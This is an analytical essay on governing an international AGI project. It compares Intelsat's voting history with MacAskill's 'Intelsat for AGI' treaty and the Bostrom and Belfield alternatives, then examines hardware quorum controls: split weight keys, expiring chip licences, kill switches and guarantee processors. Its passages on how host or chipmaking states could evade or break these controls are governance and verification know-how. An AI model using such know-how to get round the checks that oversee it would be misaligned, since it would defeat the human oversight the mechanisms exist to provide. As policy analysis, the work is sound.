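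In August 1962 Congress passed a law founding the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the general public the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the law let him supervise its dealings with foreign governments.

Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. An international committee set policy, while Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Comsat was also the largest owner and cast the American votes on the committee.

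Votes followed each country's estimated use of the system, which the negotiators worked out from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico added to the American share. Comsat began with 61% of the votes according to the annex to the 1964 agreement, or 60.1% according to Forethought. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. This guarantee fits only the 61% figure, because 83% of 61 is 50.6, while 83% of 60.1 is 49.9.

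This majority was enough for ordinary business. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. If the other three sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, perhaps because the Americans listened to their partners, or because the partners saw little point in forcing votes they would lose.

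### The members' complaints and the new rules of 1973

European governments complained throughout the 1960s about Comsat's conflict of interest. Comsat managed the system for all the members, represented the United States on the committee that supervised its work, and owed its shareholders a profit. It also held most of the committee's votes, so the committee could not discipline it.

Contracts were another grievance. Members could expect work in proportion to their investment only if their firms matched other bidders on price and quality. American firms had most of the experience, so they won most of the work. Hughes Aircraft built the first satellite, Early Bird, under a contract that Comsat had placed before Intelsat existed. The people who ran the system were mostly Comsat employees, so foreign engineers had few chances to learn on the job.

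Ownership of the hardware was more balanced. The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their investment, and each country could own the earth stations on its territory. All members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. But for Intelsat's first decade, the United States was the only member with rockets that could put a communications satellite into the high orbit the system used. When France and Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, Washington agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially. The experience helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

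The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. American negotiators expected to lose ground in these talks, but had accepted that in 1964 to get a quick deal. The talks opened in February 1969, the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new rules took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which every member state had one vote.

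The new board of governors, which supervised the work, still weighted votes by use. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of weight. The United States, the largest member, had 40% of the votes and could block the first route alone, but nearly all the other governors together could overrule it by the second.

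Management also passed slowly from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff. Santiago Astrain, a Chilean engineer, became Intelsat's first Secretary General in 1973 and its first Director General at the end of 1976. Comsat continued to do technical work under contract until 1979. The United States kept some influence, since the headquarters stayed in Washington and the next three permanent Directors General were all Americans, two of them former Comsat executives. But they answered to a board on which the American share had fallen to about a quarter by the 1980s, as other countries' traffic grew. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

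### Nine founders and a 52% share

MacAskill adapted the early version of this model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which Forethought published on 26 January 2026. He calls the piece work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but he is specific about points that most authors leave vague.

MacAskill's proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding states. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the semiconductor industry depends on their companies. The industry depends even more on Taiwan's companies, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. Both could buy shares in the project as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese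 Taipei".

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times the level at which the MIRI treaty would ban training, because the project is meant to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, with a head start over everyone else. Non-member states that keep to the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive part of the profits, access to some of the models, and promises that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. States that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

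The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project might share only some, according to a reply in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

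The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for states in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote.

Founders invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would also be the main funder. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the states in good standing receive their 10% free, as the text seems to intend, the investors in the other 90% would have to pay the whole cost. Their shares would come to about $578 billion for the United States, $167 billion for the other founders and $256 billion for the remaining buyers. Congress could therefore withhold more than half of the project's funding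 in a single vote.

### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States can block any of them because all other equity adds up to only 48%. Whether the United States could also pass a major decision alone depends on how much of the equity carries a vote, and MacAskill does not work through the cases.

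The figures below are calculated from his percentages, counting each 1% of equity as one point. They assume that votes match equity exactly, that every state entitled to vote does so, and that "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the votes cast. The proposal is unclear about whether the 10 reserved points would carry votes, so the table shows both possibilities.

| Who holds the 23 points on sale | Do the 10 reserved points vote? | Votes cast | American share | Points the United States needs from others for two-thirds |
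|---|---|---|---|---|
| States hold all 23 | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| States hold 13, companies 10 | Yes | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| States hold 1, companies 22 | Yes | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Companies hold all 23, or nobody has bought them | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| States hold all 23 | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| States hold 11, companies 12 | No | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Companies hold all 23, or nobody has bought them | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

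If the reserved points carry votes, the United States has two-thirds of the vote alone once companies hold 22 or more of the 23 points on sale. If they do not, 12 are enough. Governments would probably want to buy some of these shares for the votes, so companies may never hold as many as 22. Unsold shares are a bigger problem, because nobody has bought any of the 23 points on the day the project opens, and the United States starts with at least 67.5% of the votes cast. It would keep its two-thirds majority until other states had bought more than one point (or more than 11, if the reserved points carry no votes). In that time the members would probably choose the AI company and settle the basic rules for the model's behaviour.

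A treaty could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including shares that carry no vote. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points. Forethought's summary of the plan gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests that MacAskill had something like this in mind. But the draft treaty says only that votes are proportional to equity and that companies have no votes, which together produce the problem.

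These percentages don't guarantee the eight allied founders any influence, even when every point is voted. The United States could get the extra 14.7 points it needs from a few rich states that had bought shares, or from a mix of those and states in good standing, without any votes from Britain, Japan or Germany. In Intelsat's first years, by contrast, the United States needed at least some votes from the other founders.

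### The rule missing from the draft treaty

The body of the proposal solves this by requiring major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder counts equally toward the second requirement, so New Zealand would count as much as Germany. With nine founders, six would have to agree. The United States would therefore have to persuade five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block a decision. The United States and the other Five Eyes members make only five, so at least one of the four chip-industry states would also have to agree.

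The plain-English treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only a two-thirds "vote share". It also omits the kill switches and the divided model weights. MacAskill introduces the appendix as a fuller version of the same plan, so he probably left these provisions out by accident. But governments would sign the treaty rather than the essay, and the three missing provisions are the ones that restrain the United States most. Amendments count as major decisions, so the United States could initially amend the treaty alone.

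Another clause has a similar gap. It puts half of the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so read literally, the clause would allow all of the computing power to be in the United States. The body of Forethought's proposal makes it fairly clear that the second half is meant for the other founders.

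The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting threshold. In the draft treaty, the list covers choosing the AI company, limiting the values and goals that the company gives the model, releasing models and their weights, excluding members and enforcing the rules. It omits the budget, hiring, site security and the approval of members' large training runs. It also omits starting or stopping the project's own runs, although a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote could cover that. Washington alone would decide anything not on the list. Intelsat's partners had more say in 1964, when budgets, contracts and launches all needed some allied votes.

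Some founders might not get a seat on the board. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would be represented, and the eight allies would together hold 15%, an average of less than 2% each. If they split that 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1%.

### How far the plan restrains the United States

Forethought's introduction to the series describes the core idea of MacAskill's plan as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while letting the United States "call the shots day to day". MacAskill does not claim that this makes the partners equal. He thinks the US government would reject anything stricter, and that without a joint project the United States would probably dominate AI anyway, through its own government or its companies. The plan therefore only has to be better than one state acting alone.

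MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give another reason to involve several governments. They worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a kind of world government. In a deliberately simple model, they suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four such leaders would all have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

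The exponent in that calculation depends on the voting rules, and is four only if four governments have to agree. Under Intelsat for AGI, it is one for ordinary decisions. For major decisions, it is six if the founders' rule applies, and one if that rule is absent and the United States has two-thirds of the votes. The calculation also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent of each other. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the essay, objects that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own political opponents, so politics in several democracies could go wrong at the same time.

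The draft treaty also gives the project no immunity from American law. Its data centres in the United States would be under American jurisdiction, as would an American contractor and its staff. In June 2026 the US government cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models with a single directive. A similar order could shut the allies out of a model they had helped pay for, and the founders would have no vote on it. Comsat's partners had a milder form of this problem, because the American president could supervise the company that managed their satellites.

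The other founders could have real leverage. ASML's machines come from the Netherlands, and Japan, Germany and South Korea supply other essential parts and materials. Forethought's history argues that the United States depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. That is true of building the computers, but less so of running them. A satellite call needs an earth station at each end, so Intelsat's members could withhold something useful every day. Once a data centre in Virginia has its chips, it can train a model without Dutch help. The allies therefore have the most bargaining power before the chips arrive, which is probably when they should insist on the founders' rule and the kill switches.

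Timing is also less favourable than it was for Intelsat. MacAskill's treaty is interim, like Intelsat's 1964 agreement, and members must agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's partners could safely wait for permanent terms because American dominance in satellites was likely to fade. If an intelligence explosion happens, American dominance in AI might grow, and the founders could still be negotiating up to five years after AGI was developed. MacAskill and Hadshar also want fixed voting weights, because a state that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its votes. That makes sense, but fixed weights would remove the mechanism that gradually reduced the American share of Intelsat.

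The physical checks are probably stronger than the votes. Half of the computing power would be on allied soil, where American police would not guard it and the host governments could disconnect it. The kill switches would also cover the American data centres, but their strength depends on whether one founder could use them alone or several would have to act together, which MacAskill does not specify. If New Zealand could stop a trillion-dollar training run by itself, every founder would have an effective veto over the project's daily work, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that puts the United States in charge.

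In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept kill switches. He offers a softer version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. But the United States could then keep using its own chips even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

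He also worries about slow decisions, bureaucracy, and the concentration of so much power in a single project, compared with well-regulated private companies. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems do what their developers intend.

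On balance, the plan would be modestly better than an American project without partners, mainly because of the sites abroad and the information that board members would receive. But the allies would have little power to restrain the project they were paying for unless the treaty included the founders' rule, which would limit what values the model has and when the project releases it.

### A company or an American programme instead

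Two other designs do without an international organisation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI companies. The three plans differ most over who employs the engineers and who controls the facility.

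| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say | The United States on ordinary decisions, two-thirds of the votes on major ones | The company, within the laws of its host state | The US government, after consulting the others |
| Who employs the engineers | AI companies under contract | The AGI company | Private partners and subcontractors |
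| Who controls the site | Half the computing power is in the United States, half in other founding states | The company, perhaps with many data centres abroad | US security agencies, on American soil |
| How other states could stop the work | Votes on major decisions, kill switches | Seizure of local data centres, perhaps shared kill switches | Withdrawal of money, staff or supplies |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes his model as close to the status quo. His main example is a single "AGI Corp", an American company with shareholders all over the world. Governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares up to a limit such as 20% per country. Voting power need not be proportional to investment. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests that one class of shares might carry 1 vote each, another 10 and a third 1,000. Holders of 1,000 shares in the top class would then outvote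 holders of 999,999 in the lowest, so whoever allocates the top class would largely decide who controls the company.

The engineers would be ordinary employees with a single employer, which avoids the divided loyalties of seconded staff. But the host government could still insist on vetting technical staff, block a product, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met its safety standards. Bostrom suggests that very fast progress might require government representatives inside the company.

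Foreign investors would need some assurance that the US government would not take the company over. Bostrom argues that American property law might protect them better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue in American courts. He cites the Manhattan Project to show how international promises can fail. Britain had written promises from 1943 and 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war, but a 1946 American law cut it off from the atomic technology it had helped develop.

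The argument is sound about money, but compensation would give a foreign government cash in place of its influence over AGI, a poor substitute if AGI is as important as Bostrom expects. Washington might not even need to take the shares. Bostrom notes that the government can already restrict the voting rights and access to information of foreigners who invest in American defence companies. He would add protections such as data centres in several countries and kill switches that work only if a set number of governments act together. These protections closely resemble MacAskill's and would do more than the shares to preserve foreign influence.

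Bostrom's plan could start without a treaty, and private investors could fund it. Existing AI companies would also prefer it to working as contractors. But he accepts that an official project might seem more legitimate to other countries and that an American company would pay most of its taxes in the United States.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying and consulting the allies. He considers several voting systems and concludes that each could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The allies' influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining, their complaints afterwards and their ability to leave. He mentions an allied project without the United States as a possible threat, but doubts that it would be credible, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military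 protection.

The computing clusters would be in the United States, and its national security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Control over personnel security would give Washington a veto over individual staff. Belfield says many secure government facilities require citizenship, examine employees' finances and private lives, and rule out people with close relatives in hostile countries. A Dutch or Korean engineer working for a subcontractor from their own country would still need American permission to enter the building. MacAskill's plan could lead to the same result at its American sites, because the draft treaty does not specify who would guard them or clear the staff.

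Belfield's closest analogy is the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. An American company leads it, allied governments share the costs, and how much each government contributes affects its access to technology and its place in the queue for aircraft. The lead state can also push a partner out. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had put more than a billion dollars into the programme and Turkish companies made hundreds of parts for the jet. The programme found other suppliers, and the aircraft built for Turkey stayed in the United States.

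## Chips and model weights that need several states' consent

If the host country's guards can ignore a partner's vote, that partner needs some control over the machines themselves. Several researchers have therefore proposed quorum control, under which chips would not run, or model weights could not be decrypted, until a set number of governments had consented electronically. MacAskill's two-thirds rule for decrypting the model weights is one example. If the technology worked, it would matter much less who employed the engineers, because engineers loyal to one government could not start the machines until enough other governments had consented.

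### Splitting a key

The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so it is easier to encrypt them with a single key, a long secret number, and divide the key among the states than to divide the weights themselves. The standard method is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits the key into n shares, any k of which are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 or fewer reveal nothing about it.

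The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 42, and any two of three states should be able to rebuild it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line y = 42 + 5x. The three states receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 42. A state with only one point can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so its share fits every possible key.

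For six of nine states, a curve with five random coefficients replaces the line:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It takes at least six points to determine such a curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so someone with only five shares learns nothing about the key.

Secret sharing protects the key only while it is in pieces. Once six states have combined their shares on one machine, whoever controls that machine could keep the whole key and use it again without asking them. Cryptographers have ways to decrypt jointly without ever assembling the key, but the decrypted weights still have to be on a chip before anyone can use the model. Secret sharing can therefore control the first time a model is unlocked, but continuing control has to come from the chips. The model would also stay locked forever if four of the nine states lost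 or destroyed their shares.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a regularly renewed permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the permits as temporary passwords that each unlock a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down.

The most detailed early design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It would add licensing to existing chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them. Each licence is a small file with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip goes through these steps:

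1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this particular chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If so, it records the number as used and adds the licence's allowance of clock cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

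Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days.

Most proposed kill switches for chips work by withholding permission to continue rather than by sending a "stop" signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block such a signal, so withholding permission is the only reliable method. Under the proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body could pause AI development by refusing to renew chip licences. The pause would begin only when the current licences ran out. Shorter licences would bring it about faster, but they would also create more occasions for a quarrel or a late reply to halt the work by accident.

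Petrie suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, should have to sign each licence, so that someone who stole one regulator's key could not issue licences. The same arrangement could give several states a say, with the chip storing each government's public key and counting valid signatures. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need signatures from all participating governments, a majority or any one of them. Requiring every signature gives each government a veto, whereas if one signature is enough, a government can cut off another's chips only if all the others also refuse to sign.

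### Nine states and a shared site

Suppose nine states share a computing site whose chips run only if all nine sign, and each state independently has a 5% chance of refusing in any given year. The chance that all nine keep signing for a year is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The site would therefore have about a 37% chance of a stop each year, or roughly one stop every three years.

If the chips need only six signatures, it takes four refusals to stop them. The chance of j refusals is C(9, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j states from nine. Adding this up for four to nine refusals gives 0.064%, or about one year in 1,600. (This treats all refusals in the same year as simultaneous, so it is slightly too high.)

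| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Yearly chance of a stop | Dissenting states that the rest can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 37% | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.1% | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.84% | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.064% | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 4 |

The six-signature rule removes each state's veto. Even if three governments were convinced that a training run was dangerous, the other six could continue it. A low chance of a stop is an advantage only if most stops would be mistakes or blackmail. If the kill switch exists because one government might notice a danger that the others miss, it loses most of its value under this rule.

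The figures also assume that the states decide independently, which is unlikely because allies share intelligence and smaller ones may depend on a larger one for their defence. If four of the nine always follow the same leader, one government's decision produces all four refusals, and the chance of a stop under the six-signature rule rises from 0.06% to about 5%. Likewise, a lead state that could count on five partners' signatures could run the chips without anyone else's consent.

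States also react to the same events. Suppose that one year in fifty brings an alarming accident that gives each state a 50% chance of refusing, and that states refuse slightly less often in other years, so each still averages 5%. The chance of a stop under the six-signature rule is then about 1.5%, more than twenty times the figure if states refused independently. Under the nine-signature rule, the chance falls slightly, to 33%. The very low probabilities in the lower rows of the table are therefore the least trustworthy.

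### Rules that no state can change alone

A licence either lets a chip run or stops it, whatever the chip is doing. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective device, a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", in work commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. A sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all the AI chip's data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processor could confirm, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain number of FLOP, without disclosing anything else about it. If sensors detected tampering with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

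The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on large training runs without a safety test. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which the processor accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, has signed them. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so owners cannot avoid a new rule by not installing it.

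Expiry creates a risk of blackmail. If the approvers could not agree on the next rules, all the chips would lock, so one approver could demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. This works less well in a very small group, because two of three approvers could together refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

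A unanimity rule lets the most worried state stop a training run from starting, but it also lets the state least worried about AI block new restrictions. Aarne and Petrie also consider a supermajority vote, but they expect major states to resist it, since the others could agree on a rule that slowed down the chips or models one state relied on. They say a state needs n − k votes to block a change that requires k of n, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If six of nine states must sign, for example, blocking takes four refusals, because three would still leave six signatures.

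Smaller states could act together as a single approver. That would give a country like Brazil a fraction of one vote, more than it would have under MIRI's draft treaty.

Aarne and Petrie discuss giving chips a permanent minimum set of permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip locked because its rules had expired could still run small jobs or models already known to be safe, so a dispute over AI research would not shut down every service that used AI. But a permanent minimum is very hard to design, because nobody could reliably correct its mistakes later.

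The same devices could protect model weights after decryption. The developer could encrypt a model so that only certain guarantee processors could decrypt it. A partner state could then use the model privately on its own chips but could not copy or alter it. The developer could not take the model back, which would have helped the foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The partner would lose this protection if its chips also needed regular American signatures.

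### The people in the factory

These devices would move some inspectors from the data centre to the factory. States would have to check how a guarantee processor was made before they could trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing one representative of each major bloc in every production facility at all times. An international official might have to authorise manufacturing equipment before it could produce a different design. Factory staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies, so someone would have to decide whose checks to accept.

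A party other than the manufacturer would test the chips and closely examine a small random sample. If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

If two blocs cannot agree on a manufacturer, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the processors' outputs matched. This would work like paired inspectors, and third countries would again have to trust the two blocs not to collude.

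### What is ready in 2026

Almost no chips or model weights yet need several states' consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated them on a four-level scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels.

| Rating | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Site inspections, power monitoring, export controls |
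| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's rough location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Off-switches in chips, hardware-enforced licences, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Approval of training runs by several parties |

Quorum control is therefore in the lowest category. Software that requires several signatures is common, for instance in cryptocurrency wallets, so the cryptography is not the difficulty. Ansari lists other open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one does not respond. The technology for remote disablement is rated "requires R&D", and the politics are rated "speculative" because many states would refuse to give anyone else that power.

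The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. But the ratings fit the slow progress to date. In 2024 Petrie thought a simple firmware version of licensing could be ready within a year. Two years later, Ansari still lists hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Ansari's standard is stricter, however, because Petrie's minimal version was not designed to withstand physical attacks.

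Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began now would finish in 2032 at the earliest. By then, chip production may be less concentrated in a few companies, which would make it harder to require the new features everywhere.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports even wider disagreement among the experts the board consulted in 2025. Their estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

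Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, instead ask whether a control regime can stop violations at monitored sites, bring all new chips under monitoring and find existing chips that are unmonitored. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two tasks feasible, partly because someone can always cut the power to a monitored site. Finding hidden sites is much harder. Satellites can usually detect an unconcealed site with about 10,000 H100s, but detection gets much worse below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave open who would run the regime. Cutting the power, their last resort, therefore depends on whoever controls the supply, as it does for the imagined council.

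### Advantages of the host and the chipmaker

Quorum control can stop a host from running the machines alone, but not from shutting them down. In the nine-state example, the six-signature rule gave a 0.06% yearly chance of a stop. That chance rises to about 5% if all the chips are in one state, because that state can also cut the power. It rises to about 10% if a second state can stop the work by withholding essential parts or updates, and the signature rule then restrains those two states less than the other seven.

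A host with physical possession of the chips can also expel inspectors and study the chips in its own laboratories for years, and nobody can promise that a lock will withstand a rich state indefinitely. Ansari notes that the security features in today's commercial chips are meant mainly to protect cloud customers from each other and do not protect the AI chip itself from physical attack. Early guarantee devices would therefore still need occasional inspections, as Petrie and colleagues accept, and a register of each device's owner and location.

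The state that designs or makes the chips has a different advantage. Its engineers know the design best, and its companies may install the public keys and sign the firmware. Other states would have to trust that nobody had added a backdoor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks states would need to audit the hardware and software together, and Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design whose designers justified every choice to experts from the other side. Even after a perfect audit, that state's government could use its legal power over its companies to block updates and replacements.

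Chip-making states can also leave the agreement more easily. They could go back to making chips without locks, while states that import their chips would have to accept the locks or do without. Many unlocked chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The United States, which has by far the most computing power, would gain most from any that stayed outside the agreement.

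### Tamper evidence, delay and warning

Supporters reply that the locks do not have to be unbreakable. Ansari compares them to International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, which aim to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. Breaking into chips one at a time is slow and expensive, and a state that wanted to use thousands would probably leave traces inspectors could find. Returning to ordinary chips also takes time, because the state has to make and install them. Aarne and Petrie argue that this delay would give the other states a chance to react.

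Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show how much warning would be enough. Two rivals each value keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first to cheat would otherwise win, cheating does not pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement holds if p is below 74%. Early detection keeps p closer to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once. But the limit on p is very sensitive to W, which reflects how much states want to win. If W is 2, p must be below 56%, so the agreement can tolerate little delay in detection.

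The model also supports an argument against locks. If one state secretly unlocks its chips while its rival's remain locked, the rival needs longer to catch up, so p is higher. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. But if an agreement without locks collapsed, every state would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power at once, and the race that followed could be very fast.

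A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The United States and China could each respond to the other's cheating by resuming their own AI development, and the Netherlands could stop exporting lithography machines. New Zealand has no comparable response, so a warning would help it mainly if a stronger partner were willing to act.

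## Shared research machines in Europe: EuroHPC and CERN

European governments already share large computers by relying on contracts, budgets and a common court, without any locks on the chips. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), based in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers and places them in national computing centres. Its members are the European Union, about 30 states and a few industry associations. No existing body is closer to a multilateral compute facility, although EuroHPC serves researchers rather than inspectors, and its members trust each other far more than the United States and China do. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is older and better known, and several proposals for shared AI research use its name.

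### Who buys, owns and operates a supercomputer

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets the basic rules for the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The Joint Undertaking buys the largest machines, known as high-end supercomputers, and is their sole owner. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one, and the state where it stands pays the rest, sometimes with partner states. For mid-range machines, the Union pays at most 35%, and the Joint Undertaking co-owns them.

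A hosting entity, in practice a national computing centre, houses and operates the machine. The Joint Undertaking's governing board picks the centre in a competition, on criteria such as cost, experience and the quality of the building. The centre's government must promise its share of the money in advance. A state that already hosts a large machine must wait at least five years before competing for another. A joint AI project could borrow this rule to stop one host from accumulating most of the hardware.

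Before the purchase, the Joint Undertaking and the centre sign a hosting agreement. The centre agrees to give outside users their access, protect their data, count the hours they use and send the board an audit report every January. The agreement also sets out who is liable if something goes wrong and what happens to the machine at the end of its life. EU law governs the agreement, the host state's law applies where EU law does not cover a matter, and disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

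The Joint Undertaking has its own employees, who work under the EU's staff rules and have the same legal immunities as other EU staff. National experts on secondment can join them. The staff organise competitions, sign contracts and monitor how the centres use the machines. But the hosting entity is a national institution, and its ordinary employees are the ones who can replace a faulty part, block an account or switch the computer off. The Joint Undertaking accepts no liability for damage caused by how the centre operates the machine.

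### How votes and computing time follow the money

The European Commission casts half the votes on the governing board on behalf of the Union. It can therefore block any decision but cannot pass one alone, whereas the United States had an outright majority in Intelsat's early years. How the states divide the other half depends on the subject. They have equal votes on administrative matters, such as appointing the executive director. To choose a hosting entity, the Commission needs the support of at least 55% of the participating EU member states, representing at least 65% of those states' combined population.

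Contributions matter most in decisions about a particular machine, such as approving its supplier or deciding whether to sell it, scrap it or transfer it to the host. States vote on these decisions in proportion to what they have committed to that machine, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. The Commission has 50%. If one state has paid the whole of the non-Union half, it has the other 50%, so each has a veto. If several states have shared the cost, the Commission needs the votes of states that paid at least half of their joint contribution. The Commission and the other states can therefore outvote a host that paid half or less of that contribution.

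The Union also gets computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, up to 50%, and the host state or its group of partners gets the rest. Researchers in the EU and in countries associated with its research programmes can compete for the Union's hours, so a Latvian team can use a machine to which Latvia has not contributed directly. At most a fifth of the Union's hours can go to commercial customers, who pay market prices.

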